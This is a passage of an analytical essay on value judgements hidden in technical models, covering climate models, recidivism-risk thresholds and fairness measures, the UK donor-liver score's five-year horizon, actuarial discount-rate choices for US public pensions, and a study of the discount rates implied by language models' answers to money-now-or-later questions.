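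Climate modellers can't improve everything at once. If they care most about average global temperature, they may accept a cloud formula that gets temperature right but makes rainfall less accurate, and the next team will build on that formula. After thirty years, the model's strengths and weaknesses depend partly on what its builders thought important and the order in which they worked. Nobody could list all those decisions. It would also be impossible to reverse one of them and rerun the model, because later modules compensate for the errors of earlier ones.

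Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. But climate scientists estimate uncertainty partly by comparing the results of different models, so the probabilities they report already depend on the priorities of earlier modellers. An actuary can change the discount rate, leave everything else alone and print the results side by side, but a climate modeller can't do the same with a priority set in 1995.

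But values can help cause a result without being a reason for it. According to Sterkenburg, Ward considers it trivial that all science is "causally downstream of values", since values affect which projects scientists pursue. Modellers who concentrated on temperature because governments cared about it weren't favouring a high or low figure by doing so, and measured warming can expose a model that predicts too much of it. Biddle and Winsberg's argument is strongest where such checks are scarce, as with rainfall in one region sixty years from now. A farmer there gets a vaguer forecast than a finance ministry that wants the global average temperature. Neither can tell how much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the problem and how much from what earlier modellers thought worth their time.

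### Outcome, horizon and threshold

Statistical and machine-learning models use patterns in past cases to predict outcomes in new ones. Their developers have to choose what to predict, how far ahead to look and, if the prediction will guide a decision, how high a probability should trigger action.

The choice of which outcome to predict matters even when the data are perfect. A court tool that predicts any new arrest may rate someone who often gets caught with drugs as a higher risk than someone who is less likely to be arrested but much more likely to be violent. A tool that predicts violent crime would reverse the order.

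The time horizon can also reverse which defendant is ranked as riskier. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest, all of it in the next two years, and another has a 10% chance every year. Over two years the second defendant's risk is 19%, below the first defendant's 30%. Over ten years it is 65%, more than twice the first defendant's. Both the two-year and ten-year forecasts are accurate, and the court's choice between them depends on whether it cares about the months before a trial or the years after a sentence.

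To see what a threshold involves, let p be the probability that a defendant will reoffend if released. Let cFP be the harm of a false positive, which here means detaining someone who wouldn't have reoffended, and cFN the harm of a false negative, releasing someone who does. Correct decisions count as harmless. Detention has an expected harm of (1 − p)cFP and release has an expected harm of p × cFN. Detention is the less harmful choice when p is above

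t = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a judge thinks wrongful detention is twice as bad as a missed offence, detention is justified only when the probability of an offence is above 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. The trustee's discount rate came from the same kind of ratio.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 400 have a 20% risk, 300 a 40% risk, 200 a 60% risk and 100 an 80% risk. The table shows what happens on average.

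| Judgement about the two errors | Threshold | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released and reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless detention is twice as bad | 67% | 100 | 20 | 320 |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| A missed offence is three times as bad | 25% | 600 | 280 | 80 |

A developer who leaves the software at 50% has chosen the middle row. With the same forecasts, a court could detain a third as many people or twice as many.

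The formula also works backwards. Someone who finds a 25% threshold in a program can infer that it makes sense only if a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention, and can then ask whether anyone believes that. The inference fails if the probabilities are inaccurate, or if the threshold was set for another reason, such as the number of places in a jail, in which case the ratio may not describe anyone's opinion.

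### Biddle on predicting recidivism

Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) traces these choices through the development of tools such as COMPAS, which US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Sterkenburg notes that Biddle finds value judgements when developers frame the problem, choose data, trade accuracy against explainability, pick a definition of fairness and decide what form the output should take. Whoever deploys the tool must then decide how much to reveal about how it works.

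The fairness stage has caused the most argument. Critics of COMPAS objected that its false positive and false negative rates differed between groups of defendants. Later work showed that it met another standard of fairness, which requires that people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally can't satisfy both standards.

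In a hypothetical example, a tool flags people as high-risk in two groups of 1,000, where 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, it catches 70% of those who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend. It flags 500 people in group A, including 150 who won't reoffend, and 300 in group B, including 90 who won't. Since 500 people in group A and 700 in group B won't reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 30% of those people in group A but only about 13% in group B.

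A developer can defend the tool by saying that a flag means the same thing for everybody. A defendant from group A who wouldn't reoffend can answer that he was more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar defendant from the other group. Better data may improve the predictions for both groups, but it can't settle which kind of fairness matters more. If the developer tests for one kind and the court is told only that the tool "passed a fairness test", that choice is buried. Developers shouldn't be blamed for failing to meet both standards, since mathematically they can't, but they still have to say which one they chose.

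### Is every modelling choice a value judgement?

Johnson goes further than Biddle. She sets aside distorted data and commercial pressure and asks whether even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to worldly pursuits, could build a value-free algorithm for real decisions.

1. Any set of data is consistent with many different generalisations, a problem that philosophers call underdetermination.
2. To prefer one generalisation, a scientist or a learning program needs assumptions that go beyond the data.
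3. Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that these assumptions can come from epistemic values, such as accuracy and simplicity.
4. But people need social values to choose between epistemic values or to apply them, as when simplicity led researchers to test a drug as if everyone were male.
5. So even the ideal engineer's algorithm contains social values.

A pension fund whose returns averaged 7% over thirty years might go on earning 7%, or its returns might drift down to 5%. The record is consistent with both, so an economist who forecasts 7% is assuming that the future will resemble the past in a particular way. It is a further question whether she has also made a judgement about taxpayers.

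Sterkenburg thinks the step from underdetermination to social values is too quick. He distinguishes a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a model, from the trained model it produces, and criticises Biddle for using "algorithm" for both. He also distinguishes stating a problem from solving it. A developer states the problem by choosing what to predict, which errors to penalise and which fairness measure to meet, and so defines what would count as a good answer. Underdetermination arises afterwards, when the program has to generalise from limited data.

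At that point, Sterkenburg argues, the assumptions can have purely epistemic motives. He gives the example of a chemist who finds that some samples of a salt have a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples do, because she already believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Her assumption goes beyond the data, but she makes it because she thinks it is true. Sterkenburg also points out that if nothing can ultimately justify reasoning from the observed to the unobserved, as David Hume's problem of induction suggests, social values can't justify it either. Showing that an assumption goes beyond the evidence therefore doesn't prove that it rests on a value judgement.

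His position is closer to Johnson's than this suggests. He accepts that practical considerations shape developers' assumptions when they build real systems, and that problems and solutions are hard to keep apart. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. The network had trouble with writing styles that weren't in the training data. The team had good technical reasons for the network's design, but someone still had to judge that Buffalo's handwriting was representative enough. Johnson allows that the value-free ideal might survive in one narrow process, updating probabilities on a fixed set of evidence, but she objects that programs restricted to it would have implausibly little use.

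Sterkenburg's objection keeps the accusation of burying value judgements from applying to everything. If underdetermination alone were enough, the chemist would bury one each time she generalised about salt. It is more useful to ask who could foreseeably gain or lose from a particular choice. An economist who assumes that returns will be steady is guessing about markets. But if she knows that her client will charge a city the rate she picks, and she picks the middle of her range without saying so, she buries a value judgement.

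### The score for donor livers

The UK's liver score combines an openly chosen aim with a technical limit that few patients could have found. In November 2013 a working unit of NHS Blood and Transplant began to compare ways of offering livers, with instructions to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later it recommended offering livers by "transplant benefit", and the scheme started in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

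score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Whenever a suitable liver becomes available, a program calculates a score for each eligible patient from 16 facts about the patient, including age, and 6 about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Some of the scheme's value judgements are easy to find and dispute, such as the 10% share of livers set aside for patients with "variant syndromes". These patients may have severe symptoms but a lower risk of death, so they would rarely come first on a survival score. Because they make up about 10% of patients joining the waiting list, the program sends a randomly chosen 10% of livers at this stage to a separate list for them, ordered by waiting time. In the scheme's first ninety months the program sent them 491 of 4,910 livers, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver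 Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

The time horizon is less obvious because the policy defines the score by "expected survival" without saying over how many years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that the score uses a five-year follow-up because longer-term data weren't available when the scheme began. Someone who lives for thirty years after a transplant therefore gets no more credit than someone who lives for five, and the organisations argue that this underestimates the benefit for younger people.

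Attia, Webb and colleagues measured how the score treats age in a 2024 modelling study that the charities cite. They combined the records of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023 with representative synthetic data, and calculated scores for 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker by three standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their scores were nearly twice as high.

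| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The five-year limit, about 1,826 days, leaves little room for differences in survival after a transplant. The two age groups differ by only 26 days in survival after a transplant, but by 598 days in survival without one. The score therefore depends mostly on a patient's predicted survival without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant had presented the scheme as a move from need to benefit, but the limit brought back much of the emphasis on need, with age as an important part of the estimate.

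A simplified example shows how much depends on the horizon. Suppose a 35-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 25 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. The figures without a transplant come from the study's medians, and those with one are invented.

| Years ahead that count | Gain for the 35-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | First offer goes to |
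|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 65-year-old |
| 10 | 7.6 years | 9.3 years | 65-year-old |
| 15 | 12.6 years | 11.3 years | 35-year-old |
| 25 | 22.6 years | 11.3 years | 35-year-old |

The order changes at about 13.7 years. Planners could instead count every year and discount the later ones, as a pension fund discounts later payments. The 35-year-old would then come first at any discount rate below about 13.5%. The five-year limit is a much cruder form of discounting, which applies a rate of zero for five years and gives later years no weight.

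The designers set the limit because they didn't want to predict beyond their data, which is an epistemic reason of the kind Sterkenburg describes. But the limit still involved a value judgement. Extending the predictions would have risked errors about distant years, while leaving those years out treated them as worthless, which most disadvantages people who have many years to gain.

The horizon is only one cause of the age gap. With a longer horizon, the score would still predict that older patients die much sooner without a transplant than equally sick younger ones. Attia, Webb and colleagues warn that biases in waiting-list data, as well as the restricted follow-up, may make the predictions less accurate. A longer horizon would also increase younger patients' expected survival without a transplant, which would offset part of their gain. Anyone proposing a new horizon would have to re-estimate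 survival both with and without a transplant.

The modelling also doesn't prove that the scheme as a whole is unfair, because it calculated scores and didn't follow actual offers. But agediscrimination.info reported in 2023 that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years without harming survival after transplants, and that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. The later record is more mixed. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

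Someone who wants to save those closest to death may think older patients should come first, if the model is correct about how soon they would die, but anyone who wants to gain the most years of life will object to ignoring every year after the fifth. NHS Blood and Transplant says publicly that it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants, which fits the second aim better than the score does.

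### What happened to the score afterwards

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score since 2018. Its statisticians re-estimated the parameters in October 2022, but the charities were still objecting to a five-year limit in April 2025. In May 2023, after its committees discussed it, the organisation set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the statistical analysis had found that factor significant. The weight would be zero whether the committees thought the statistical link was misleading, which is a question of fact, or thought that a hospital stay shouldn't earn a patient priority, which is a value judgement.

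The organisation also made a plain mistake on 11 September 2019, when an untested change to the program altered how many patients appeared on the list for each liver. It removed the change eight days later. Adjustments that needed agreement and new software have taken far longer. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to a draft of the official review, the charity PSC Support says that some agreed changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

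PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The charity says these patients commonly wait longer than others for a transplant, but that they have benefited from how livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are allocated. These livers, which account for about a quarter of transplants since 2018, go to the local centre instead of being allocated by the score, so doctors there have some scope to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity wants to keep this arrangement until a new system has been shown to work.

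According to the charity, the draft review recommended no longer using age as an unadjusted variable in the score, allowing patients to appeal, and giving them a tool to calculate their own priority. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still listed age among the patient's characteristics. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that its statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. Manas (2025) announced in his year-end message in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the modelling study, would help lead its implementation.

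The draft also proposed a score based on need, which might include quality of life. The designers of such a score might no longer have to decide how many years after a transplant should count, but they would have to decide how many months of unbearable itching or exhaustion count as much as a given risk of death. PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients.

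## What happens when the valuation is delegated to human experts

The statisticians behind the UK's liver score work for the organisation that runs the scheme. Most US pension boards hire an outside firm of actuaries to value the benefits they have promised, though some of the largest plans employ their own. This is delegation, which means handing a task to a person or system that must settle details the instructions leave open. Actuaries are professionally trained and share a standard, so the differences between their valuations give a baseline for the effects of delegation under fairly good conditions.

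### Who proposes the rate and who approves it

A pension plan's board of trustees, or sometimes another public body, has the final say over the plan's assumed return and therefore usually its discount rate. According to NASRA's *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2017), whoever sets the assumed return typically works with one or more actuaries. Lauletta's *Who Measures Long-Term Liabilities?* (2026) describes how boards and actuarial firms divide the work. The board invites bids and signs a multi-year contract with a firm. The firm values the plan every year or two. Every few years it also compares its assumptions with what happened and proposes changes, on which the trustees vote.

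US actuaries follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Selection of Assumptions for Measuring Pension Obligations* (2023). An actuary may calculate a liability with a discount rate that somebody else chose, subject to rules about assessing and disclosing it. When she recommends a rate herself, it should suit the purpose of the measurement and not be significantly optimistic or pessimistic, although she may add a margin for bad outcomes. Under the standard, different actuaries "may choose different reasonable assumptions", so two of them can give the same board different numbers without breaking a rule.

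Trustees rely on the proposal partly because many of them lack the technical background to judge the alternatives. They also tend to know the firm well, since the median relationship in Lauletta's data lasts nine years. Besides the rate, the actuary recommends how many years to spread investment gains and losses over before counting them in full, and how quickly to pay off a shortfall.

The firm has its own interests. Its clients can replace it, and some would welcome a smaller liability, but if it understates the cost of pensions, it risks its reputation and may end up in court.

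### What changes when a plan changes actuary

Lauletta, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether the choice of firm affects the reported figures. His data cover 234 state and local plans from 2001 to 2022, with about 95% of the assets and members of US public pensions. Comparing one firm's clients with another's wouldn't be enough, because a firm might simply attract healthier plans. He therefore treats each reported figure as the sum of several parts:

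reported figure = plan effect + year effect + firm effect + effect of the plan's size, pay, pensions and assets + whatever is left over

The plan effect captures whatever stays the same about a plan, and the year effect captures whatever affects all plans in the same year. Lauletta estimates the firm effect from plans that change actuaries. Suppose a plan is 78% funded under firm A, then moves to firm B and reports 82%, while similar plans that kept their actuaries gained one point. The remaining three points count as the difference between B and A. If another plan moves from B to C, he can also compare A with C, even if no plan moved between them. He found 227 switches, which connect 220 plans and about 35 firms.

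Lauletta ranks the firms by their effect on the funded ratio. For otherwise comparable plans, the firm three-quarters of the way up the list reports a ratio five percentage points higher than the firm a quarter of the way up. The same comparison gives a gap of about 6% in the liability and 0.24 points in the discount rate. Firms that tend to report high funded ratios also tend to report low liabilities. As a check, he applies the method to things an actuary can't influence, such as the number of members and their average salary, and finds that the firm explains almost none of the variation.

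On average, a pension plan's reported figures don't change dramatically when it switches actuarial firms. The exception is a move between two small firms, meaning firms that have served plans in fewer than five states. After those moves, the reported liability and the required contribution fall and the funded ratio rises, mostly two to three years later. Lauletta thinks some boards may be shopping for a more favorable valuation. He adds that the pattern doesn't prove manipulation, because firms may also update assumptions or spread out investment gains differently around a switch. The same pattern would appear if a board dismissed an actuary for being too pessimistic.

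The evidence on small firms in general is weaker. In years when a small firm does the valuation, plans report funded ratios about 2.3 points higher and liabilities about 3% lower, but both results are significant only at the 10% level. In the same regressions, required contributions are higher under small firms by about 4 points of payroll, which doesn't fit the idea that small firms are lenient.

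### After a firm is sued

Lauletta finds that actuarial firms become less cautious after a client sues them for making pensions look too cheap. He identified nine malpractice suits against seven firms between 2005 and 2021 and used the first suit against each firm. The largest settlement was in Alaska's suit against Mercer, which paid $500 million in 2010 and denied wrongdoing. He followed the sued firms' other clients from four years before the suit to three years after, and compared them with plans whose actuaries had not been sued.

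After a suit, the other clients' funded ratios rose by about two points, their liabilities fell by about 2%, and their required contributions fell as well. Discount rates rose by only about 0.05 points, which at a duration of 11 would lower the liability by roughly 0.6%. Similarly, when Lauletta controls for the rate, about 1.5 points of the 2% fall remain. He warns against reading too much into that check, because the suit itself affects the rate. But it suggests that most of the change came through settings that get much less attention than the discount rate, so a trustee who watches only the rate could miss it.

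Lauletta suggests that sued firms become more generous to keep their remaining clients. The result doesn't depend on any single suit, and the plans' membership and pay show no similar change. But there are only seven suits, and not all of them concerned public pensions. Albuquerque's suit against Segal, for instance, was about a health plan, and the court ruled for Segal. Lauletta also follows plans after they leave the sued firm, so a different actuary may have produced some of the later valuations.

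### How much the choice of firm matters

Lauletta estimates the total effect of these differences by recalculating every plan's liability as if the same firm had valued them all. If that firm were at the 75th percentile, with higher reported liabilities than three-quarters of the others, the national total for 2022 would be $134 billion (2.1%) higher. At the 90th percentile, it would be $552 billion (8.8%) higher. Separately, he estimates that the generosity that followed the lawsuits reduced reported liabilities by about $50 billion.

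Neither of the larger figures measures how far plans understate what they owe. Lauletta chose firms from the cautious end of the range, and the method doesn't show that those firms are right. A firm from the other end would lower the total. The choice of firm also matters much less than the choice between the two sides' rates. Even $552 billion is less than a sixth of the $3.5 trillion that Giesecke and Rauh added to the 2022 shortfall by discounting at Treasury yields.

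The size of the firm effects is uncertain. Because plans rarely switch firms, anything unusual that happens around a switch can look like a difference between firms. In a simple calculation that allows for plans' size and assets, the choice of firm accounts for 13.6% of the remaining variation in funded ratios and 11.6% of the remaining variation in discount rates. Correcting for this problem reduces both shares to below 4%. The correction works only for firms with enough switches, so it leaves out some of the small firms that interest Lauletta most, and he regards the corrected figures as a lower bound. He calls his national totals illustrative, gives no confidence intervals for them, and labels the paper "Preliminary and incomplete".

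The evidence that firms have different habits is fairly good, because the differences are consistent across several measures. The size of those differences is much less clear, and the claim about motives is inferred from timing.

### When the rate steers the investments

Brown and Wilcox warned that basing the discount rate on expected returns can reward riskier investment, and this holds whoever chooses the rate. Suppose trustees expect shares to earn 8% and bonds 5%. A fund with half its money in each can justify a rate of 6.5%. If both expected returns fall by one point, the same portfolio justifies only 5.5%, and the reported liability goes up. The trustees can accept that, or keep the 6.5% by increasing the fund's shareholding from 50% to 83%.

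*Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates* (Andonov, Bauer and Cremers, 2016) looks for this behaviour by comparing US public funds with US corporate funds and with public and private funds in Canada and Europe. Regulators require the other funds to base their discount rates on high-quality bond yields, so they can't raise the rate by buying shares.

The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 7% in 1994 to less than 2% in 2012. US public funds responded by taking more risk. The fall of roughly five points was associated with a 15-point rise in the proportion of their money in risky assets (shares, high-yield bonds and alternatives such as private equity). The other funds showed no such increase. Among US public funds, a 10% increase in the proportion of retired members was associated with a 5.9% increase in the allocation to risky assets and a discount rate 0.75 points higher.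 Among the other funds, it was associated with a 1.7% decrease in risky assets, as one would expect of funds that have to pay pensions sooner.

The comparison helps test two obvious explanations. If American investment culture were the cause, US corporate funds should behave the same way, and if public ownership were the cause, Canadian and European public funds should. But besides their accounting rule, US public funds are also unusual in being exempt from the federal rules that make private plans pay off shortfalls, which could encourage risk-taking too. Andonov and colleagues find that US public funds earned about half a percentage point a year less than their benchmarks, and say that poorer skill or political pressure might explain this.

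The Center for Retirement Research's *Impact of Public Sector Assumed Returns on Investment Choices* supports the main finding. Public plans hold riskier assets than private ones, even after the Center's researchers control for other differences, and public plans assume higher returns on a given portfolio than most investment professionals do. Conversely, in a September 2026 paper, CalPERS staff (2026) list lower risk as a benefit of cutting the discount rate, because the fund would then invest in less risky assets.

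Unlike weather forecasters, trustees can influence what they forecast. If they want to keep a 7% rate, they can buy assets that justify it. An outsider who checks the rate against the portfolio will find that they agree, and may never ask whether the trustees chose the portfolio to fit the rate.

### The vote in Sacramento

On 19 August 2026 the board of the Sacramento County Employees' Retirement System (SCERS), a fund of about $16 billion, considered advice from its actuary, Segal, to cut the assumed return from 6.75% to 6.50%. SCERS's *Actuarial Experience Study* (2026) gives the cost of Segal's full set of changes, and most of that cost comes from the lower assumed return. Employers' contributions would rise by about $39 million a year, from 27.5% of payroll to 30.2%, and workers' by about $12 million a year, from 11.2% to 12.0%. The unfunded liability would grow by $412 million.

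The presidents of the probation officers' and deputy sheriffs' associations spoke against the cut. A third union, for engineering technicians, wrote that the board could phase in some of the employers' increase over two or three years, while workers would pay theirs in full from July 2027. SCERS's *Minutes Regular Meeting of the Board of Retirement* (2026) record that the board voted 7–0 to adopt Segal's other assumptions without the cut.

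The next day SCERS (2026) explained that the case for a lower rate was "not compelling enough to justify the resulting increase" in contributions. This is a judgement about inductive risk, because the board decided that the evidence wasn't strong enough given what acting on it would cost. It didn't claim that Segal's forecast was wrong.

In Segal's study, the value judgement is in the "risk adjustment". Segal adds 2.50% for inflation and 5.71% for returns above inflation, then subtracts 0.15 points for expenses and 0.66 to turn an average return into a typical compound one, which gives a forecast of 7.40%. Subtracting a risk adjustment of 0.90 points lowers this to 6.50%, with a 62% chance that the fund will earn at least that much over 15 years. An adjustment of 0.65 points gives 6.75% and a 58% chance.

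The formula for the trustee's best rate can convert these odds into a judgement about how much worse it is to overestimate the return than to underestimate it. A 62% chance of success leaves a 38% chance of falling short, which fits the view that overestimating is about 1.6 times as bad. The 58% chance that the board accepted fits a ratio of about 1.4. The trustees may never have thought in those terms, and Segal says its confidence levels are most useful for comparing one review with another.

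That comparison is revealing, although a change in Segal's method in 2023 means that figures before and after it don't match exactly.

| Review | Assumed return | Risk adjustment | Chance of earning it over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.50% | 1.27 points | 64% |
| 2014 | 7.50% | 0.92 points | 60% |
| 2017 | 7.00% | 0.50 points | 57% |
| 2020 | 6.75% | 0.29 points | 54% |
| 2023 | 6.75% | 0.90 points | 62% |
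| 2026, as Segal advised | 6.50% | 0.90 points | 62% |
| 2026, as the board decided | 6.75% | 0.65 points | 58% |

The board's rate became less cautious between 2012 and 2020, even though the board cut it by three-quarters of a percentage point. Forecasts of returns fell faster, so the margin between the forecast and the rate shrank, and the chance of meeting the target dropped by ten percentage points. In 2026, SCERS announced that its board "maintains" the assumption of 6.75%, but the forecast had fallen from 7.65% to 7.40% since 2023, so the board gave up about a quarter of its margin by leaving the rate alone.

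National averages can mislead in the same way. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *How Has the Decline in Assumed Returns Affected Plan Costs?*, public plans have lowered their assumed returns because they expect less inflation, while the returns they assume above inflation have risen.

Still, because the vote was public, anyone in Sacramento can find out who voted, what the actuary advised, what the alternative would have cost each group and which unions objected. None of this would be visible if Segal had quietly proposed 6.75% and the board had approved it. The case also shows that an actuary who depends on clients doesn't always tell them what they want to hear.

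Other boards have also set higher rates than their actuaries advised. In September the board in Kern County, California, kept its rate at 7.00% although its actuary, Segal, had advised 6.75%, according to KCERA's *Actuarial Experience Study 2026* (2026). In 2012 CalPERS's actuary recommended a cut from 7.75% to 7.25%, and the board cut the rate to 7.50%. These three cases don't show how often boards overrule their actuaries.

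The minutes record the debate only as "Following discussion", so a reader who didn't watch the live stream can't tell whether a trustee doubted the forecast or wanted to protect workers' pay. The announcement gives the 62% and 58% as the odds "in a given year", but Segal calculated them over 15 years. The equivalent odds for a single year are about 53% and 52%, so the announcement makes the extra caution look larger than it would be in any one year. The announcement also gives the funded ratio as 94%, while Segal's study, which smooths investment gains over several years, gives 90.1% for the same date.

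The trustees adopted Segal's new assumptions about deaths, disability, resignations and retirement in the same motion. Segal estimated that these would reduce the unfunded liability by $115 million, more than a fifth of what its economic assumptions, including the lower rate, would have added. No speaker at the start of the meeting mentioned these non-economic assumptions.

The county's supervisors appoint four of the trustees, the director of finance has a seat automatically, and employees and retirees elect the others. Andonov and colleagues find that US public funds with more politicians and elected members on their boards tend to use higher discount rates. In Sacramento, the supervisors' appointees and the members' representatives voted the same way, and employers and workers would both have paid more from 2027 if the cut had passed. No trustee is accountable to the taxpayers and workers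 of the 2040s, who would gain most from a bigger margin.

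## The discount rates that language models apply when none is given

Sacramento's trustees were given a proposed rate and could vote it down. Someone who asks a language model (an AI system trained on text that responds in words or code) whether to take money now or wait for more may never mention a rate, but the answer still implies one. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured these implied rates in 16 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between May 2024 and November 2025.

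### A hundred dollars now or more later

The prompt told the model to choose for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum after a delay, and to explain its choice. The prompt gave no information about the user's age, savings or debts, or about interest rates.

The researchers used four delays. For one month they offered every amount from $100.10 to $105 in steps of 10 cents, and for six months from $100.50 to $115 in steps of 50 cents. For one year the offers ran from $101 to $120, and for five years from $111 to $250, both in steps of a dollar. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions in case a model favoured whichever came first. Each model therefore answered 4,800 questions.

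To turn the choices into a rate, they used the fact that someone with a yearly rate r should be indifferent between $100 now and

X = 100 × e^(rT)

after T years. This is continuous compounding, in which interest earns further interest at every moment, so 5% works out at 5.13% over a year. At a rate of 5%, the switching point is $105.13 for a one-year delay and $128.40 for five years. A perfectly consistent chooser would take the $100 whenever the later sum was smaller than that and wait whenever it was larger.

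Actual models switch less sharply. Suppose a model always takes $100 now over $104 or less in a year, always waits for $108 or more, and chooses each option half the time in between. The researchers try every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 points. For each rate, they measure the gap between the model's choices and those of a perfectly consistent chooser with that rate, as a share of the range of sums tested. In this example, the best fit is about 5.8%, with a gap of 8%. The reliability score is one minus the gap, here 0.92, and a model that chose at random would score 0.5. The overall rate is the one that fits best on average across the four delays.

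An odd implied rate might reflect bad arithmetic, so the researchers ran a second test in which the prompt also said the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate. At 7%, for example, $100 now is equivalent to $107.25 in a year, and the researchers offered $106, $107, $108 and $109. A model that could apply the rate would take the $100 now over the first two amounts and wait for the others. The competency score is the share of correct choices across all four delays and rates from 1% to 20%.

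### Rates from 3.8% to 11.4%

The table lists the models from the lowest implied rate to the highest.

| Model | Implied rate, all delays | One month | Five years | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
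| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
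| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% | 0.75 | not tested |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 | 0.97 |

When the prompt stated a discount rate, the 15 models that took the second test chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both applied a stated rate almost perfectly, but when the prompt gave none, their implied rates differed by a factor of three.

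Newer models tend to be more reliable, but their rates aren't converging. The rate applied by Anthropic's models fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The rate applied by Google's models rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, to 11.3% for the preview of its successor that November. A user who switched to the newer model could get different advice from the same request.

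Small changes to the prompt mattered far less. The researchers told six of the models the user's name, trying 36 names that Americans tend to associate with white or African-American women or men. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in implied rates, and the name explained 0.3%, which could easily be chance. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a significant difference, averaging 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. A gap of that size would lower the present value of a payment due in 20 years by about 13%.

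Applying the extreme rates to the promise of $100,000 in 20 years shows how much the choice of model could matter over a longer period. With continuous compounding, the present value is 100,000 × e^(−20r). At GPT-5 mini's 3.8%, that is about $46,800, close to the economists' figure. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4%, it is about $10,200, well under half of what a typical US public plan would set aside. A fund that started with $10,200 and earned 7% a year would have about $40,000 when the payment was due.

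This calculation is only an illustration, because the test covers small personal choices with delays of up to five years and doesn't show what any model would pick for a pension fund. A model valuing a public plan might copy the plan's own 7% or look up a Treasury yield, regardless of what it advises people to do with $100. Fish and colleagues see their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open how far the implied rates apply in other settings.

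### What the implied rate includes

Most of the models had a higher implied rate at one month than at five years. In one of its 20 answers to the same question, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It explained that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and an extra $5 wasn't worth "the mental load of a future receivable". These are sensible considerations, but they have little to do with patience. A fixed amount of trouble also translates into a very high yearly rate when the delay is short. If the trouble of waiting is equivalent to losing $2, the implied rate from that alone is about 24% for a month and 0.4% for five years.

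When no discount rate is given, the rate implied by a language model's answer combines the user's likely patience, the risk of not being paid and the trouble of waiting. The answer alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Valuing a pension at the default-free rate leaves these considerations out.

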